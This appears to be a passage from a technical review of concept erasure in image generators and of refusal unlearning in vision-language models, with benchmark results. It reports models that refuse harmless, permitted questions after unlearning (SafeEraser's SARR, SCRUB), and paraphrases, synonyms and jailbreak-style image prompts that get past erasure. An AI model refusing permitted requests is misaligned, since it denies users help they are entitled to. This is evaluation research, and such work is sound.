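Other methods for autoregressive generators also rely on training. VCE, from Han and colleagues, builds pairs of images that differ in the unwanted concept and trains the model to prefer the one without it. EAR, an earlier adaptation of ESD, updates the model on separate windows of the token sequence. Shakibania and colleagues tested EAR on Janus-Pro, using a version they had to train themselves, and the Coca-Cola logo still appeared in 85.6% of images. *Closing the Safety Gap* (2026) addresses generators such as Infinity, which build an image from coarse to fine. When Kumar and colleagues tested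 its method on the two Infinity models, LLaVA still recognised the erased object in 16.8% and 13.6% of images, somewhat more often than when they used BLOCK.

None of these training methods needs separate keys and values for the text, so they avoid UCE's architectural problem. They still work poorly when there are many targets to erase. Shakibania and colleagues trained a separate Obliviate adapter for each of several object classes and merged the adapters in Janus-Pro. With one or two classes, the erased objects never appeared. With three, they appeared in 12.2% of images on average, with four in 25.1%, and with five in 47.6%.

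## Refusals in models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model answers questions about images in text. Unlike an erased image generator, it can therefore refuse openly, and researchers can count its refusals. Most erasure work on these models is called unlearning. It usually aims to stop a model from giving harmful answers or stating particular facts, while still letting it recognise what is in the picture.

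Studies usually report how often the model openly refuses forbidden requests and how often it still gives a harmful answer (the attack success rate). These rates don't always add up to 100%, because a damaged model may produce gibberish. A fair test also includes harmless questions, to catch models that refuse too much.

A refusal is also weak evidence that a model has forgotten anything. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, gave three models 900 questions that their accompanying images couldn't answer. Without further instructions, the models refused 14–35% of them. Two kinds of extra training raised this to 84–95%, but up to a third of one model's responses then combined a refusal with an attempt to answer. A program that looks for phrases such as "I cannot" would count these as refusals. Moving an instruction from before the question to after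 it switched 14–24% of responses between answering and refusing, although the model's knowledge was the same.

### Two ways of taking in an image

Flamingo (2022) has cross-attention layers between the layers of a language model, and IDEFICS and Llama 3.2 Vision follow this design. The text supplies the queries and the image supplies the keys and values, which reverses their roles in an image generator. Each text position therefore receives a mixture of the image's values. *Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models* (Bhaila, Komanduri and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for the attention weights, which is the same as in an image generator apart from this reversal.

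Other models use a connector, a small network that converts image features into vectors the language model can take as input. LLaVA's connector has two layers. InstructBLIP's connector, the Q-Former, compresses the image into 32 vectors. The language model then processes the words and image vectors in one sequence, much like the joint attention in newer image generators.

### What erasing a concept from the keys would do

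What follows is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result.

To stop a Flamingo-style model from recognizing churches, an editor could apply the closed-form edits used for image generators, with image features in place of text embeddings. The target would be harder to specify, because the editor has no name to start from and every photograph of a church produces different features. The editor would need many photographs and would have to erase the directions their features share. Features of castles and town halls probably share some of those directions.

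In a photograph of a church in a meadow, simplified to one image vector for the church and one for the meadow, a text position might give the church 88% of its attention. If the edit maps the church's key to the meadow's, the two keys are the same, so each vector gets half the attention, and half of what the text position receives still describes a church. The result would also depend on the question, because each question produces its own queries.

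If the edit worked, the model would probably misdescribe the picture instead of refusing. It might mention only the meadow. If the question mentioned a church, it might answer from general knowledge about churches. The edit doesn't train the model to report that something is missing, and the unedited models that Suresh and colleagues tested tried to answer 65–86% of the questions that couldn't be answered from the images.

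The edit would not affect questions without an image, since there would be no image features to compute keys from. But in a connector model, the same W_k normally computes keys for both words and image vectors, so an edit aimed at pictures of churches could also change how the model processes text.

Another reason for doubt is that Dziekan and colleagues erased almost nothing from a 3D generator when they edited only the keys. But that generator takes its keys from text, so the comparison is loose.

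### The closest experiments

No published study appears to have tried this edit, so the evidence for vision-language models comes from other interventions. The closest is in *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which trained adapters in different parts of IDEFICS to make the model refuse harmful requests that came with an image. The table shows how often the model failed to refuse.

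| Part trained | Requests with an image | Text-only requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 100% |
| Image encoder | 50.8% | 100% |
| Cross-attention layers | 3.5% | 100% |
| Language model | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Cross-attention and language model | 0.0% | 36.1% |

Training only the cross-attention layers made the model refuse nearly all the requests with an image and had no effect on the text-only ones. This supports the inference that editing these layers can't affect answers to questions without an image. It doesn't test the rest, because the training taught the adapters to trigger refusals and didn't remove a concept from the keys.

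Bhaila and colleagues use attention to decide where to intervene. Their method, CAGUL, makes a model refuse questions about a person's health or criminal record but still answer questions about their job. The researchers worked with 400 synthetic faces and invented biographies. A small classifier checks whether the image shows someone who has asked for deletion. If so, CAGUL finds the image vectors that receive the least attention from the question, and a trained encoder rewrites them to cause a refusal. CAGUL leaves the most attended vectors alone because the model needs them to answer permitted questions about the same picture. The model's own weights, including W_k, stay the same.

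ProjectAway, a method from *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024), comes closer to erasing an object. It computes a vector for the object's name and subtracts a weighted copy from every image vector that points partly in the same direction. Later layers compute both keys and values from the changed vectors. The method was better at removing hallucinated objects than objects that were actually in the picture, which suggests that hiding a real church would be harder than correcting a mistaken mention of one.

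*Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) presents a newer method with "visual-keyed" in its name, meaning that the edit depends on what the image shows. The term doesn't refer to keys in cross-attention. The method keeps the question fixed, varies the image to find the modules that matter most for the unwanted association, and trains low-rank updates in those modules.

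### SafeEraser and excessive refusal

*SAFEERASER* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for teaching models to stop giving harmful answers. It has 2,400 images on 60 harmful topics, 600 harmless images, and 28,800 question-answer pairs in three equal sets. The forget set pairs harmful images with questions the model should no longer answer. The retain set contains harmless questions about the same topics and images. The "prompt decouple" set pairs questions from the forget set with harmless images.

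If the forget set often asks how to make the object in a forbidden picture, a model can learn to refuse that question whatever the picture shows. Shown a loaf of bread, it would refuse to explain how to make one. Chen and colleagues measure this with the Safe Answer Refusal Rate (SARR), the share of harmless images for which the model refuses a question from the forget set.

LLaVA-1.5 was trained in four ways. Gradient ascent only makes the harmful answers less likely. Gradient difference also trains on the retain set, and KL minimisation keeps the outputs on that set close to those of the original model. Preference optimisation trains the model to give a fixed refusal. The results are for the smaller model, which has 7 billion parameters. General ability is an average over standard benchmarks.

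| Method | Harmful answers | Open refusals | General ability | SARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.1% | 10.3% | 64.4 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.3 | 100% |
| Gradient difference | 2.7% | 0.0% | 26.1 | 100% |
| KL minimisation | 2.7% | 0.0% | 37.7 | 100% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.1% | 100% | 63.7 | 100% |

All four methods did very well at avoiding harmful answers, but only preference optimisation produced open refusals. The others gave meaningless replies to harmful requests, and gradient ascent also ruined the model for most other purposes. Methods that never refused a harmful request presumably have a SARR of 100% because the score counts meaningless replies as refusals. It is therefore safer to read SARR as the share of harmless questions that go unanswered.

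Chen and colleagues then also trained the models to imitate the original model's answers on the prompt decouple set. SARR fell by 66 to 73 points across the four methods and two model sizes, and the rate of harmful answers rose by at most 3 points, but 27–32% of the harmless questions still went unanswered. The extra training uses the same kind of pair that SARR tests, so the improvement may be smaller for other harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones. The improvement also depends on the balance of the training. When the researchers tripled the weight on forgetting and cut the other two weights to a third, SARR returned to 100% for both methods they tried.

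### CORE: detecting a concept, then choosing a refusal

Requests to forget something may arrive one after another, and training on a new one can disturb the refusals a model has already learned. Jin, Han and Kim (2026), in *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?*, address this problem with a method called CORE. It leaves the image encoder and the language model unchanged and adds new modules around the connector. It works as follows:

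1. For each forbidden category, a language model writes 20 descriptions of what such images show and 20 of what such questions ask for.
2. Small detectors learn to score how well an image and a question match each description.
3. A "modulator" uses these scores to identify the category, and reduces the scores of descriptions that belong to other categories.
4. A router uses the adjusted scores to choose two of 20 "refusers". Each refuser started as a copy of the connector, and its output changes the image features so that the language model writes a fitting refusal.

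The language model then receives

P(x) + β Σ α_j V_j(x)

where x stands for the encoder's image features, P is the original connector, V_j are the refusers and α_j their weights. The factor β lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the input resembles anything the model has had to forget. At β = 0 the language model receives the original features. The model therefore keeps its ability to answer, and anyone who controls the code can restore it by leaving out the refusers.

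Jin and colleagues tested CORE on 16 successive forgetting tasks. Twelve were question-answering tasks with five SafeEraser categories each, and four were image-classification tasks with 20 kinds of object each. They counted a refusal as context-appropriate only if its meaning matched the refusal they expected for that category. The table gives results after the last task, for a model built on the language model Vicuna. SCRUB updates the existing connector, while MoEAdapter and O³ train additional modules.

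| Method | Forbidden: any refusal | Forbidden: appropriate refusal | Permitted: answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 94.6% | 57.7% | 8.8% |
| MoEAdapter | 84.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% |
| O³ | 82.1% | 73.0% | 81.8% |
| CORE | 94.4% | 90.7% | 88.0% |

SCRUB and CORE refused forbidden requests almost equally often, but SCRUB also refused nearly everything else. On general benchmarks, CORE kept 96.5% of the original model's performance. With Llama 2 as the language model, CORE appropriately refused 84.5% of forbidden requests and answered 84.4% of permitted ones.

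In an ablation, switching off β cut the share of permitted questions answered from 92.9% to 7.7% but hardly changed the rate of appropriate refusals. The refusers alone therefore don't distinguish well between forbidden and permitted questions. Another part of the training promotes sharing refusers between related tasks and using different ones for unrelated tasks. Without it, appropriate refusals fell from 86.2% to 29.6%, although the model still refused 87.6% of forbidden requests in some form.

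### Does forgetting carry over between text and images?

SafeEraser and CORE both train on images paired with questions, which are expensive to collect. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, proposed that text alone may be enough, because every input to such a model ends up in the language model. They trained only that part of LLaVA, minimising

−0.5 × loss(harmful answer) + loss(refusal) + difference from the original model on harmless prompts

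The minus sign makes harmful answers less likely. After unlearning with text, LLaVA-1.5's share of unsafe answers on Jailbreak in Pieces, a set of image prompts, fell from 75.7% to 7.5%, as measured by an automatic classifier. Unlearning with images reduced the share only to 28.5% and took 14.7 hours, compared with 2.2 hours for text.

Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the weaker result to their image data, which contained only one style of picture. Their other results support this, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left 61.1% of the answers unsafe, compared with 7.9% after fine-tuning on more diverse images. But they didn't try unlearning with the diverse images, so although the study shows that broad text data can beat narrow image data, it leaves open whether images could add anything.

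Balaji and colleagues used the same three-part loss and tested transfer in both directions. They also trained only the language model. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, before and after training.

| Model | Trained on text, tested on images | Trained on images, tested on text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (two-layer connector) | 85.6% → 0.9% | 73.6% → 40.3% |
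| InstructBLIP (Q-Former) | 96.6% → 4.4% | 95.2% → 3.1% |
| IDEFICS (cross-attention) | 92.6% → 0.0% | 100% → 31.9% |

Training on text carried over to images in all three models, but InstructBLIP was the only one in which training on images carried over fully to text. Balaji and colleagues think this is because the 32 vectors from InstructBLIP's Q-Former tie images and text closely together, while LLaVA's language model can learn to treat image vectors separately.

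The evidence for this explanation is weak. The text test has only 72 prompts, and the 31.9% for IDEFICS conflicts with the 4.2% in the earlier table, although both come from training only the language model on the same data. If 4.2% is right, IDEFICS transfers about as well as InstructBLIP. The scoring is also uncertain because it counts every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, including those where LLaVA, after unlearning, repeated the question or said "I don't know". A safety classifier rated 13.9% of LLaVA's replies to the text prompts unsafe, compared with the 40.3% counted as failures by the phrase-based scoring. But the classifier missed about half of the replies that human raters judged unsafe, and about three quarters of those from models after unlearning.

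Transfer from text to images also depended on the choice of images. The test in the table used a single style of picture. On 90 more varied images, the same text-trained models failed to refuse 58–69% of the requests, and anyone with ordinary access to the model can present such images. To improve transfer, Balaji and colleagues restricted training to the parts of the language model with the most influence on the other kind of input. The share of replies to text prompts that the classifier labeled unsafe then fell from 13.9% to 1.4% for LLaVA and to zero for the other two models. But the share of LLaVA's replies without a refusal phrase rose slightly, from 40.3% to 43.1%.

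Researchers disagree about the direction of the asymmetry. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, found that training with images transfers better. They trained models to forget facts about 250 real people, places and works, then asked about each fact both with the subject's name and with a photograph in place of the name. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B still answered correctly after the most effective of their four training methods.

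| Training data | Questions with a name | Questions with a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Text only | 49.8% | 71.0% |
| Images and text | 62.9% | 45.2% |

Training on text alone removed much less when a photograph replaced the name. Training with images transferred better to text, though far from completely. All four training methods showed this asymmetry, including one that trains the model to say "I don't know", so the choice of loss is unlikely to explain the conflict with Balaji and colleagues.

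A more likely explanation is that the models had to forget different things. Declining harmful requests is a general behaviour that a language model, once trained, can apply to many inputs. When the target is a specific fact about one person, training on text may weaken the link between the person's name and the fact but leave the link from their face intact.

Excessive refusal may also make transfer from text to images look better than it is. A model that refuses too broadly after training on text will also refuse harmful image prompts, and counting refusals can't distinguish this from precise forgetting. Chakraborty et al. and Balaji et al. checked that their models still answered ordinary questions, but they didn't test harmless questions that closely resemble forbidden ones. All four standard methods in SafeEraser failed almost completely on such questions.

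Liu and colleagues have the cleaner design for testing the direction of transfer, because their two versions of a question differ only in how they identify the subject. Balaji and colleagues tested the two directions with unrelated sets of prompts, so part of the asymmetry they found may come from one set being harder than the other.

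## Tests with ordinary and indirect prompts

Most people who use an image generator only type prompts, so the simplest way to test an erasure is to type prompts and look at the pictures. Developers of erasure methods ran the first such tests, mostly with prompts that name the target. Later benchmarks also include prompts that describe the target without naming it and prompts for things that resemble it, and they test for other side effects.

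### Erasing up to 1,000 artists

Gandikota and colleagues tested how many artists a single UCE edit can erase. They took 1,000 names, erased some, put the rest in the preserve set, and generated images from everyday captions. The table gives CLIP score, FID and LPIPS. LPIPS measures how different two images look, in this case the edited model's image and the one the original model makes from the same prompt and starting noise, so 0 means no change.

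| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 14.5 | – |
| 10 | 31.5 | 15.6 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 31.2 | 15.1 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 15.1 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.1 | 72.4 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 16.8 | 85.5 | 0.47 |

With up to 100 artists erased, the images still match their captions about as well as before, but they look less like the original model's versions as more artists are erased. At 500, general image generation breaks down. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to generate good images. Another possible reason is that the text embeddings have 768 dimensions, so 500 targets can take up much of the space that ordinary words also use.

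The method's developers produced these results in 2023 on an old model, and they measured only the damage to output for everyday captions. The paper gives example images as evidence that the styles themselves were gone, but it reports no detection rate.

When the same researchers erased all ten of their object classes in one edit, a classifier found the requested object in 4.0% of images, and the CLIP score on everyday captions fell only from 31.3 to 31.0. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reported far worse results after using UCE to erase five of these ten classes at once. When prompted for the other five classes, the original model produced images with the requested object among the classifier's top five predictions 97.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the edited model. The CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 26.4 to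 21.4.

Erasing five classes should do less damage than erasing ten, so the two groups probably used different settings, such as a different anchor or edit strength. Anyone planning to erase a long list with UCE would have to repeat the test with their own settings.

### Naming a concept and describing it

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, December 2025) is a much broader benchmark. It covers 206 concepts in five domains: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 company logos and seven kinds of inappropriate content. It measures erasure of the target, survival of other concepts, computing time, image quality, and gender and ethnic bias.

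They tested ESD, UCE, MACE and Concept Ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Forget-Me-Not on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Concept Ablation fine-tunes the model to respond to the target as it does to the anchor. Forget-Me-Not fine-tunes the model to push its attention to the target's words towards zero.

Each target has prompts that name it and prompts that describe it without naming it. A short description of a dog, for instance, might mention a loyal companion with a wagging tail. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions. Four native English speakers then read a sample of them and chose the concept each described from five options. They chose correctly for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones.

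Wei and colleagues report the share of images without the target. The table instead shows the share in which a classifier found the target, first for prompts that name it and then for prompts that briefly describe it.

| Domain | Unedited | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.3% / 70.7% | 10.3% / 32.4% | 17.4% / 22.0% | 1.4% / 23.6% |
| Celebrities | 89.7% / 4.0% | 3.2% / 0.8% | 0.3% / 0.3% | 2.7% / 2.1% |
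| Artists' styles | 67.8% / 18.6% | 1.7% / 6.5% | 4.7% / 8.4% | 3.6% / 11.6% |
| Logos | 42.7% / 20.0% | 9.9% / 14.7% | 6.4% / 13.8% | 10.2% / 13.1% |

UCE, MACE and ESD all fail more often when a prompt describes the erased object than when it names it. MACE almost completely blocks the object when the prompt names it, but the object still appears in nearly a quarter of the images generated from short descriptions. With long descriptions, the share of images containing the object rises to 26.2% for UCE, 29.5% for MACE and 38.3% for ESD.

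Even so, the edits do more against descriptions than these figures suggest, because the unedited model draws the object for only 76.8% of the long descriptions. Compared with that baseline, ESD prevents about half of the images and UCE about two thirds. General damage to the model can't explain UCE's result, because the classifier still found 93.4% of other, randomly chosen objects after the edit. The descriptions' embeddings presumably overlap enough with the target's that the edit affects them too.

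The edits carry over to descriptions much less for logos. UCE lowers the detection rate by 85% for prompts with the brand's name but only by 31% for short descriptions. For styles, MACE lowers it by 95% and 38%, respectively. CASE rests on the premise that paraphrases get past edits based on names. These results show that how far this holds depends on the kind of concept and the method.

The celebrity results don't show whether erasure works on descriptions, because even the unedited model rarely produces a recognisable person from a description. If images without a recognisable person counted as successful erasures, the unedited model would score 96%. On inappropriate content, UCE did worst of the three methods in the table. For prompts that named the content, it lowered the rate from 52.9% to 37.6%, while ESD and MACE lowered it to about 19%.

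Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not hardly removed any objects in this benchmark. After Concept Ablation, the classifier still found the named object in 83.5% of images. But when Bui and colleagues tested Concept Ablation on ten classes, the target was among the classifier's top five predictions for only 3.2% of images. Wei and colleagues trained Concept Ablation for 110 steps, so their run may have been too short.

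Synonyms can also weaken an erasure. Bui and colleagues replaced names with near-equivalents, such as "chapel" for "church" and "waste collection vehicle" for "garbage truck". The rate rose from 3.2% to 32.6% for Concept Ablation and from 11.1% to 18.4% for ESD. The unedited model's rate on the same synonyms was 92.5%.

### Collateral damage to similar concepts

EMMA tests whether other concepts survive erasure, separately for randomly chosen concepts from the same domain and for the five that ChatGPT listed as most similar to the target. The table shows how often the classifier found the requested concept, first for random concepts and then for similar ones.

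| Method | Objects | Artists' styles |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94.4% / 94.5% | 67.5% / 68.7% |
| ESD | 87.8% / 74.6% | 31.3% / 20.0% |
| UCE | 93.4% / 86.0% | 39.7% / 30.2% |
| MACE | 91.6% / 79.4% | 62.4% / 58.1% |

All three methods damage concepts similar to the erased one more than they damage unrelated concepts. After the researchers erased apples, for example, a request for an orange tended to give an orange-coloured picture without the features of the fruit. The damage is greater for styles than for objects, and ESD and UCE also damage the styles of randomly chosen artists. Moon and colleagues saw the same with UCE, and preventing it would require a preserve set that lists hundreds of artists.

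*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) presents SEE, a benchmark that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Its 11 broad categories, such as "vehicle", contain 79 objects in total, such as "car". Each object has 63 variants that add a size, a colour, a material or a combination of these, such as "small red metallic car". Erasing a concept should remove everything below it in the hierarchy and leave the rest unchanged.

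The researchers generated four images for each of the 5,056 prompts with six methods. AdvUnlearn, the only one not yet introduced, adds adversarial training to make erasure more robust. CLIP, used as a classifier, gave these detection rates for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Target and its variants | Concepts to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
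| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |

The variants account for much of the incomplete erasure. For example, one model that no longer drew "a bird" still drew "a red bird". Erasure also damaged other concepts, especially those closest to the target. After the researchers erased "cup", the rate for cups fell from 92% to 8–10% across the four methods they report. The rate for wine glasses, which should have stayed the same, fell from 91% to 41–47%.

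This is far more damage than EMMA found, although both benchmarks take their objects from the same list and use the same version of Stable Diffusion. Part of the reason may be that SEE also erases variants such as "blue couch". After that erasure, none of the methods could draw a blue chair, so the edits seem to have affected the colour as well as the furniture. But this can't explain the result for wine glasses, because that test used only the plain names. Collateral damage is well established, but its size depends on the test.

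### Categories, variants and leaking attributes

Erasing a broad category had very little effect on prompts for its members. In seven of the 11 categories, every method still produced a member of the category more than 80% of the time. After UCE erased "vehicle", for example, prompts for cars, buses and other vehicles produced a recognisable vehicle in 94.2% of images, compared with 95.7% before. Whether this is a failure depends on what the operator wanted, but someone who wants no vehicles at all would have to list the types of vehicle to erase.

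Erasing "cup" halves the number of wine glasses, while erasing "vehicle" leaves the cars. A closed-form edit's effect on another concept depends on how much the two embeddings overlap, which need not follow a hierarchy of categories.

The researchers also tried to erase an object by erasing all 63 of its variants. Erasing the variants one at a time removed the object more effectively than erasing them all in a single edit. All the models they show still drew teddy bears after the single edits, but none did after the step-by-step edits. The step-by-step edits worked less well for couches, since RECE and MACE still produced something like a couch.

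UCE's formula gives one reason to expect this difference. The λ term keeps the new matrix close to the one the edit started from. A single edit starts from the original matrix, but in a series each edit starts from the result of the previous one, so the changes can add up. Suppose three variants have the same embedding, of length one and orthogonal to the anchor's, and λ is 1. One joint edit leaves a quarter of the old output, while three edits in a row each halve what remains, leaving an eighth.

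The comparison measures only the target concept, so it doesn't show how much the accumulating changes harm the model's other outputs. Kumar and colleagues' tests also measured how well other content was preserved, and UCE did worse when it erased concepts one after another than when it erased them together in a single edit.

Erasing an object can also shift its attributes to other objects in the prompt. With "couch" erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant produced two blue potted plants. On average, CLIP found the attribute on the wrong object in 35.0% of images from the unedited model, 52.1% after UCE and up to 61.1% after the other methods. For colours alone, the rate rose from 20.4% to between 45.5% and 50.1%. Size is harder to judge because the rate was already 55.3% in the unedited model, and it is often unclear what counts as a "large" doughnut.

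Cross-attention makes this kind of leak likely. Erasing "couch" leaves the key and value of "blue" largely in place, and the regions that would have formed the couch now form something else. Attention maps show that the attention to such words can move to other objects. For example, the attention to "wooden" moved from an erased bench to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

### Speed, image quality and bias

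EMMA's other three dimensions give less clear results. On object prompts, generating an image took 2.5 seconds with the unedited model and 14.7 seconds after UCE. But UCE only changes numbers in existing matrices, and Wei and colleagues counted the same number of arithmetic operations per image for both models. They attribute the extra time to the code.

FID often improved after erasure. With ESD and celebrity prompts, it fell from 130 to 84. The pictures didn't necessarily get better, because FID compares them with a reference set of everyday photographs, and replacing celebrities with more ordinary scenes brings the pictures closer to that set.

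To measure gender bias, Wei and colleagues generated images of "a person", "a man" and "a woman" in the same scenes. The score is the average similarity of the "person" images to the "man" images, minus their average similarity to the "woman" images. A positive score means the "person" images are closer to the "man" images. By CLIP similarity, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.005, and after ESD it scored 0.007 to 0.014, depending on the domain of the erased concept. UCE, MACE and Concept Ablation raised the score in some domains and lowered it in others. Forget-Me-Not lowered it in all five domains, but it started from a more biased model.

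The evidence that ESD increases bias is weak. The differences are small and disappear with a second similarity measure, which compares the structure of the images. Wei and colleagues also write that ESD consistently amplifies ethnic bias, but their table shows lower or unchanged scores for ethnicity.

### How the anchor affects other concepts

Bui and colleagues studied whether a better choice of anchor can limit the damage. They chose 25 concepts in five groups, such as dog breeds and musical instruments, and erased one concept at a time by fine-tuning. With the empty prompt as the anchor, the damage stayed mostly within the target's group. Erasing the English springer, a dog breed, clearly harmed other breeds but hardly affected most vehicles or buildings. Oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells) were exceptions. The unedited model already drew them poorly, and they got worse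 whichever concept the researchers erased.

They then tried seven anchors per target. A synonym did the least damage but also erased the least. An unrelated concept did about as much damage as the empty prompt. The best anchors were closely related concepts that look different, such as the Clumber spaniel for the English springer. A general term such as "dog" preserved the other breeds less well.

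Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), looks for such an anchor automatically during training. With ε₀ for the original model's noise prediction, ε_θ for the edited model's, c for the target and a for the anchor, it uses the objective

‖ε_θ(c) − ε₀(a)‖² + λ ‖ε_θ(a) − ε₀(a)‖²

AGE picks the anchor that maximizes this sum, and training then adjusts the weights to make the sum small. A synonym of the target gives a small first term at the start, so the search avoids it. The second term is large for concepts that the edit is currently damaging, which tend to be the target's neighbours. The anchor can be a mixture of several concepts, drawn from the 100 in a given vocabulary whose embeddings are closest to the target's.

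The choice of vocabulary shows how much the anchor matters. In this experiment the researchers erased five objects at once, including the church. The table shows how often the requested object was among the classifier's top five guesses.

| Method and source of anchors | Erased objects | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.0% | 96.2% |
| ESD, empty prompt | 11.1% | 56.1% |
| AGE, lookalikes suggested by ChatGPT | 58.2% | 96.5% |
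| AGE, common English words | 12.3% | 85.4% |
| AGE, names of ImageNet classes | 6.5% | 94.4% |

ChatGPT's lookalikes for "church" included "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine". Using these lookalikes preserved the other objects almost perfectly, but the classifier still recognised more than half of the erased objects. With names from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the search began with things closely related to a church and moved on to less similar ones, which gave a much better balance between erasing and preserving objects.

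ImageNet names have an advantage in this test because the scoring classifier was trained on the same list of classes. An anchor from that list is a label the classifier can choose instead of the erased concept. The comparison with ESD also mixes the effect of the anchor with the effect of AGE's term for protecting it, which ESD lacks. The differences between the AGE rows are better evidence that the anchor matters, since only the vocabulary changes.

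The EMMA results loosely fit this pattern. MACE replaced every object with "sky", while UCE used a broader category, such as "animal" for a cat. MACE removed named objects more completely, and UCE did less damage to similar objects. The methods differ in many other ways, though, so the choice of replacement may not explain these results.

### What the detectors miss

All these numbers depend on a program that analyses the images. A classifier with a fixed list of labels has no label for a ruined picture, so it assigns some other label and the test counts the image as a successful erasure. When Bui and colleagues used UCE to erase 25 objects at once, it got a perfect score for erasure, but the edited model could hardly draw anything recognisable. In images of 75 other objects, the requested object was among the classifier's top five labels only 0.1% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the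 original model.

Classifiers also seem to make more mistakes on images from edited models. Wei and colleagues had people label the objects in such images and compared these labels with those from three programs. They scored agreement as the number of labels on both lists divided by the number on either.

| Detector | Unedited model | Edited models |
|---|---|---|
| Object classifier | 0.97 | 0.68 |
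| CLIP | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Captioning model | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The comparison is slightly unfair because the unedited images came only from prompts that named the object, while the others also came from descriptions, which may give more ambiguous pictures. Still, the drop is large enough that small differences between erasure methods are hard to trust.

Bui and colleagues found no reliable detector for styles, so they used the CLIP score. After AGE erased one of five artists, prompts for that artist scored 22.4 on average, and prompts for the others scored 30.5. The gap suggests that the edit works, but it doesn't measure how often a person would still recognise the style in the images. The score also falls when the model gets the subject wrong or ruins the image.

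A vision-language model can sort images into more categories than violation and non-violation. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) used one to sort images into four classes: safe, partial violation, full violation and not relevant. On one set of 79 adversarial prompts, it labelled no images as full violations after RECE, but it labelled 45.6% as not relevant, compared with 3.8% for the unedited model. A test that only checked for violations would have counted all the not-relevant images as successes. Some of them may be clear pictures of something else rather than ruined images, because the label covers both.

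The judge overestimates how often erasure fails completely. Kil and colleagues compared its labels with the majority vote of human raters on 328 images. After merging the "safe" and "partial" classes, they found 82.6% agreement. The judge identified 32 of the 34 images that people considered full violations, but it also put 53 others in that class.

The choice of detector can reverse the ranking of two methods. On 1,000 adversarial prompts, a standard yes-or-no detector flagged 42.5% of the images from Kil and colleagues' own method and 12.5% of those from a rival. A vision-language model classified 15.4% of the images from Kil and colleagues' method as full violations, compared with 18.6% of the rival's. The yes-or-no detector also flags harmless pictures, such as people in swimwear, so neither ranking is clearly right. The choice seems to matter less for ordinary objects. In SEE, the detection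 rate for targets after erasure with UCE was between 28.7% and 30.1% with CLIP and with each of three vision-language models.

### From pictures to knowledge

Prompt benchmarks are good evidence about ordinary use if the prompts resemble what users type and the detector works, but they can't rule out rare failures. If a tester generates 500 images and none shows the target, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or 6,000 in a million images. The evidence also comes from older models, since EMMA, SEE and the AGE experiments all use Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 or 2.1.

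Prompts are much less informative about what a model retains. If a description produces an object that the name no longer does, the model has kept some ability to draw it, but failure to produce the object proves little. In EMMA's celebrity tests, the unedited model drew a recognisable person in 89.7% of images when the prompt gave the name, but in only 4.0% when it gave a short description. Someone testing only with descriptions might have concluded that the model had never learned those faces.

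## Searches for knowledge that survives erasure

A model that no longer draws a concept on request may still be able to draw it. Researchers look for this remaining ability, called residual knowledge, by giving the edited model something other than an ordinary prompt. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a diffusion model produces a coherent picture even from a random string of letters. So if an edited model responds to "a picture of a church" with a coherent picture of something else, it may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may still be able to draw them but no longer do so in response to the word "church".

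### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues use "avoidance" for erasure that stops the prompt from leading to a concept the model can still draw, and "destruction" for erasure that leaves the model unable to produce the concept from any input. In the guidance formula, avoidance only has to change the difference that the target's name makes to the predicted noise. Destruction also has to change how the network completes a partly formed image of the target, such as a church, when no text mentions it.

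The two mechanisms should produce different substitutes for an erased concept. A model that is still guided toward churches but can't draw them should consistently produce the nearest thing it can draw, while one that the edit steers away from churches could produce almost anything. Lu and colleagues generated 25 images per concept at increasing strengths of erasure and compared the images' CLIP vectors.

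Two simple methods, gradient ascent and Task Vector, each produced a consistent replacement. Gradient ascent reverses the normal training objective, so the network gets worse at denoising pictures of the target. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the target better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. ESD's substitutes varied more, which fits avoidance. But as the researchers acknowledge, this test can mislead, because a model that avoids the target may also have a consistent substitute. For example, a UCE edit with "temple" as the anchor for "church" should produce temples by design.

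### What seven methods left behind

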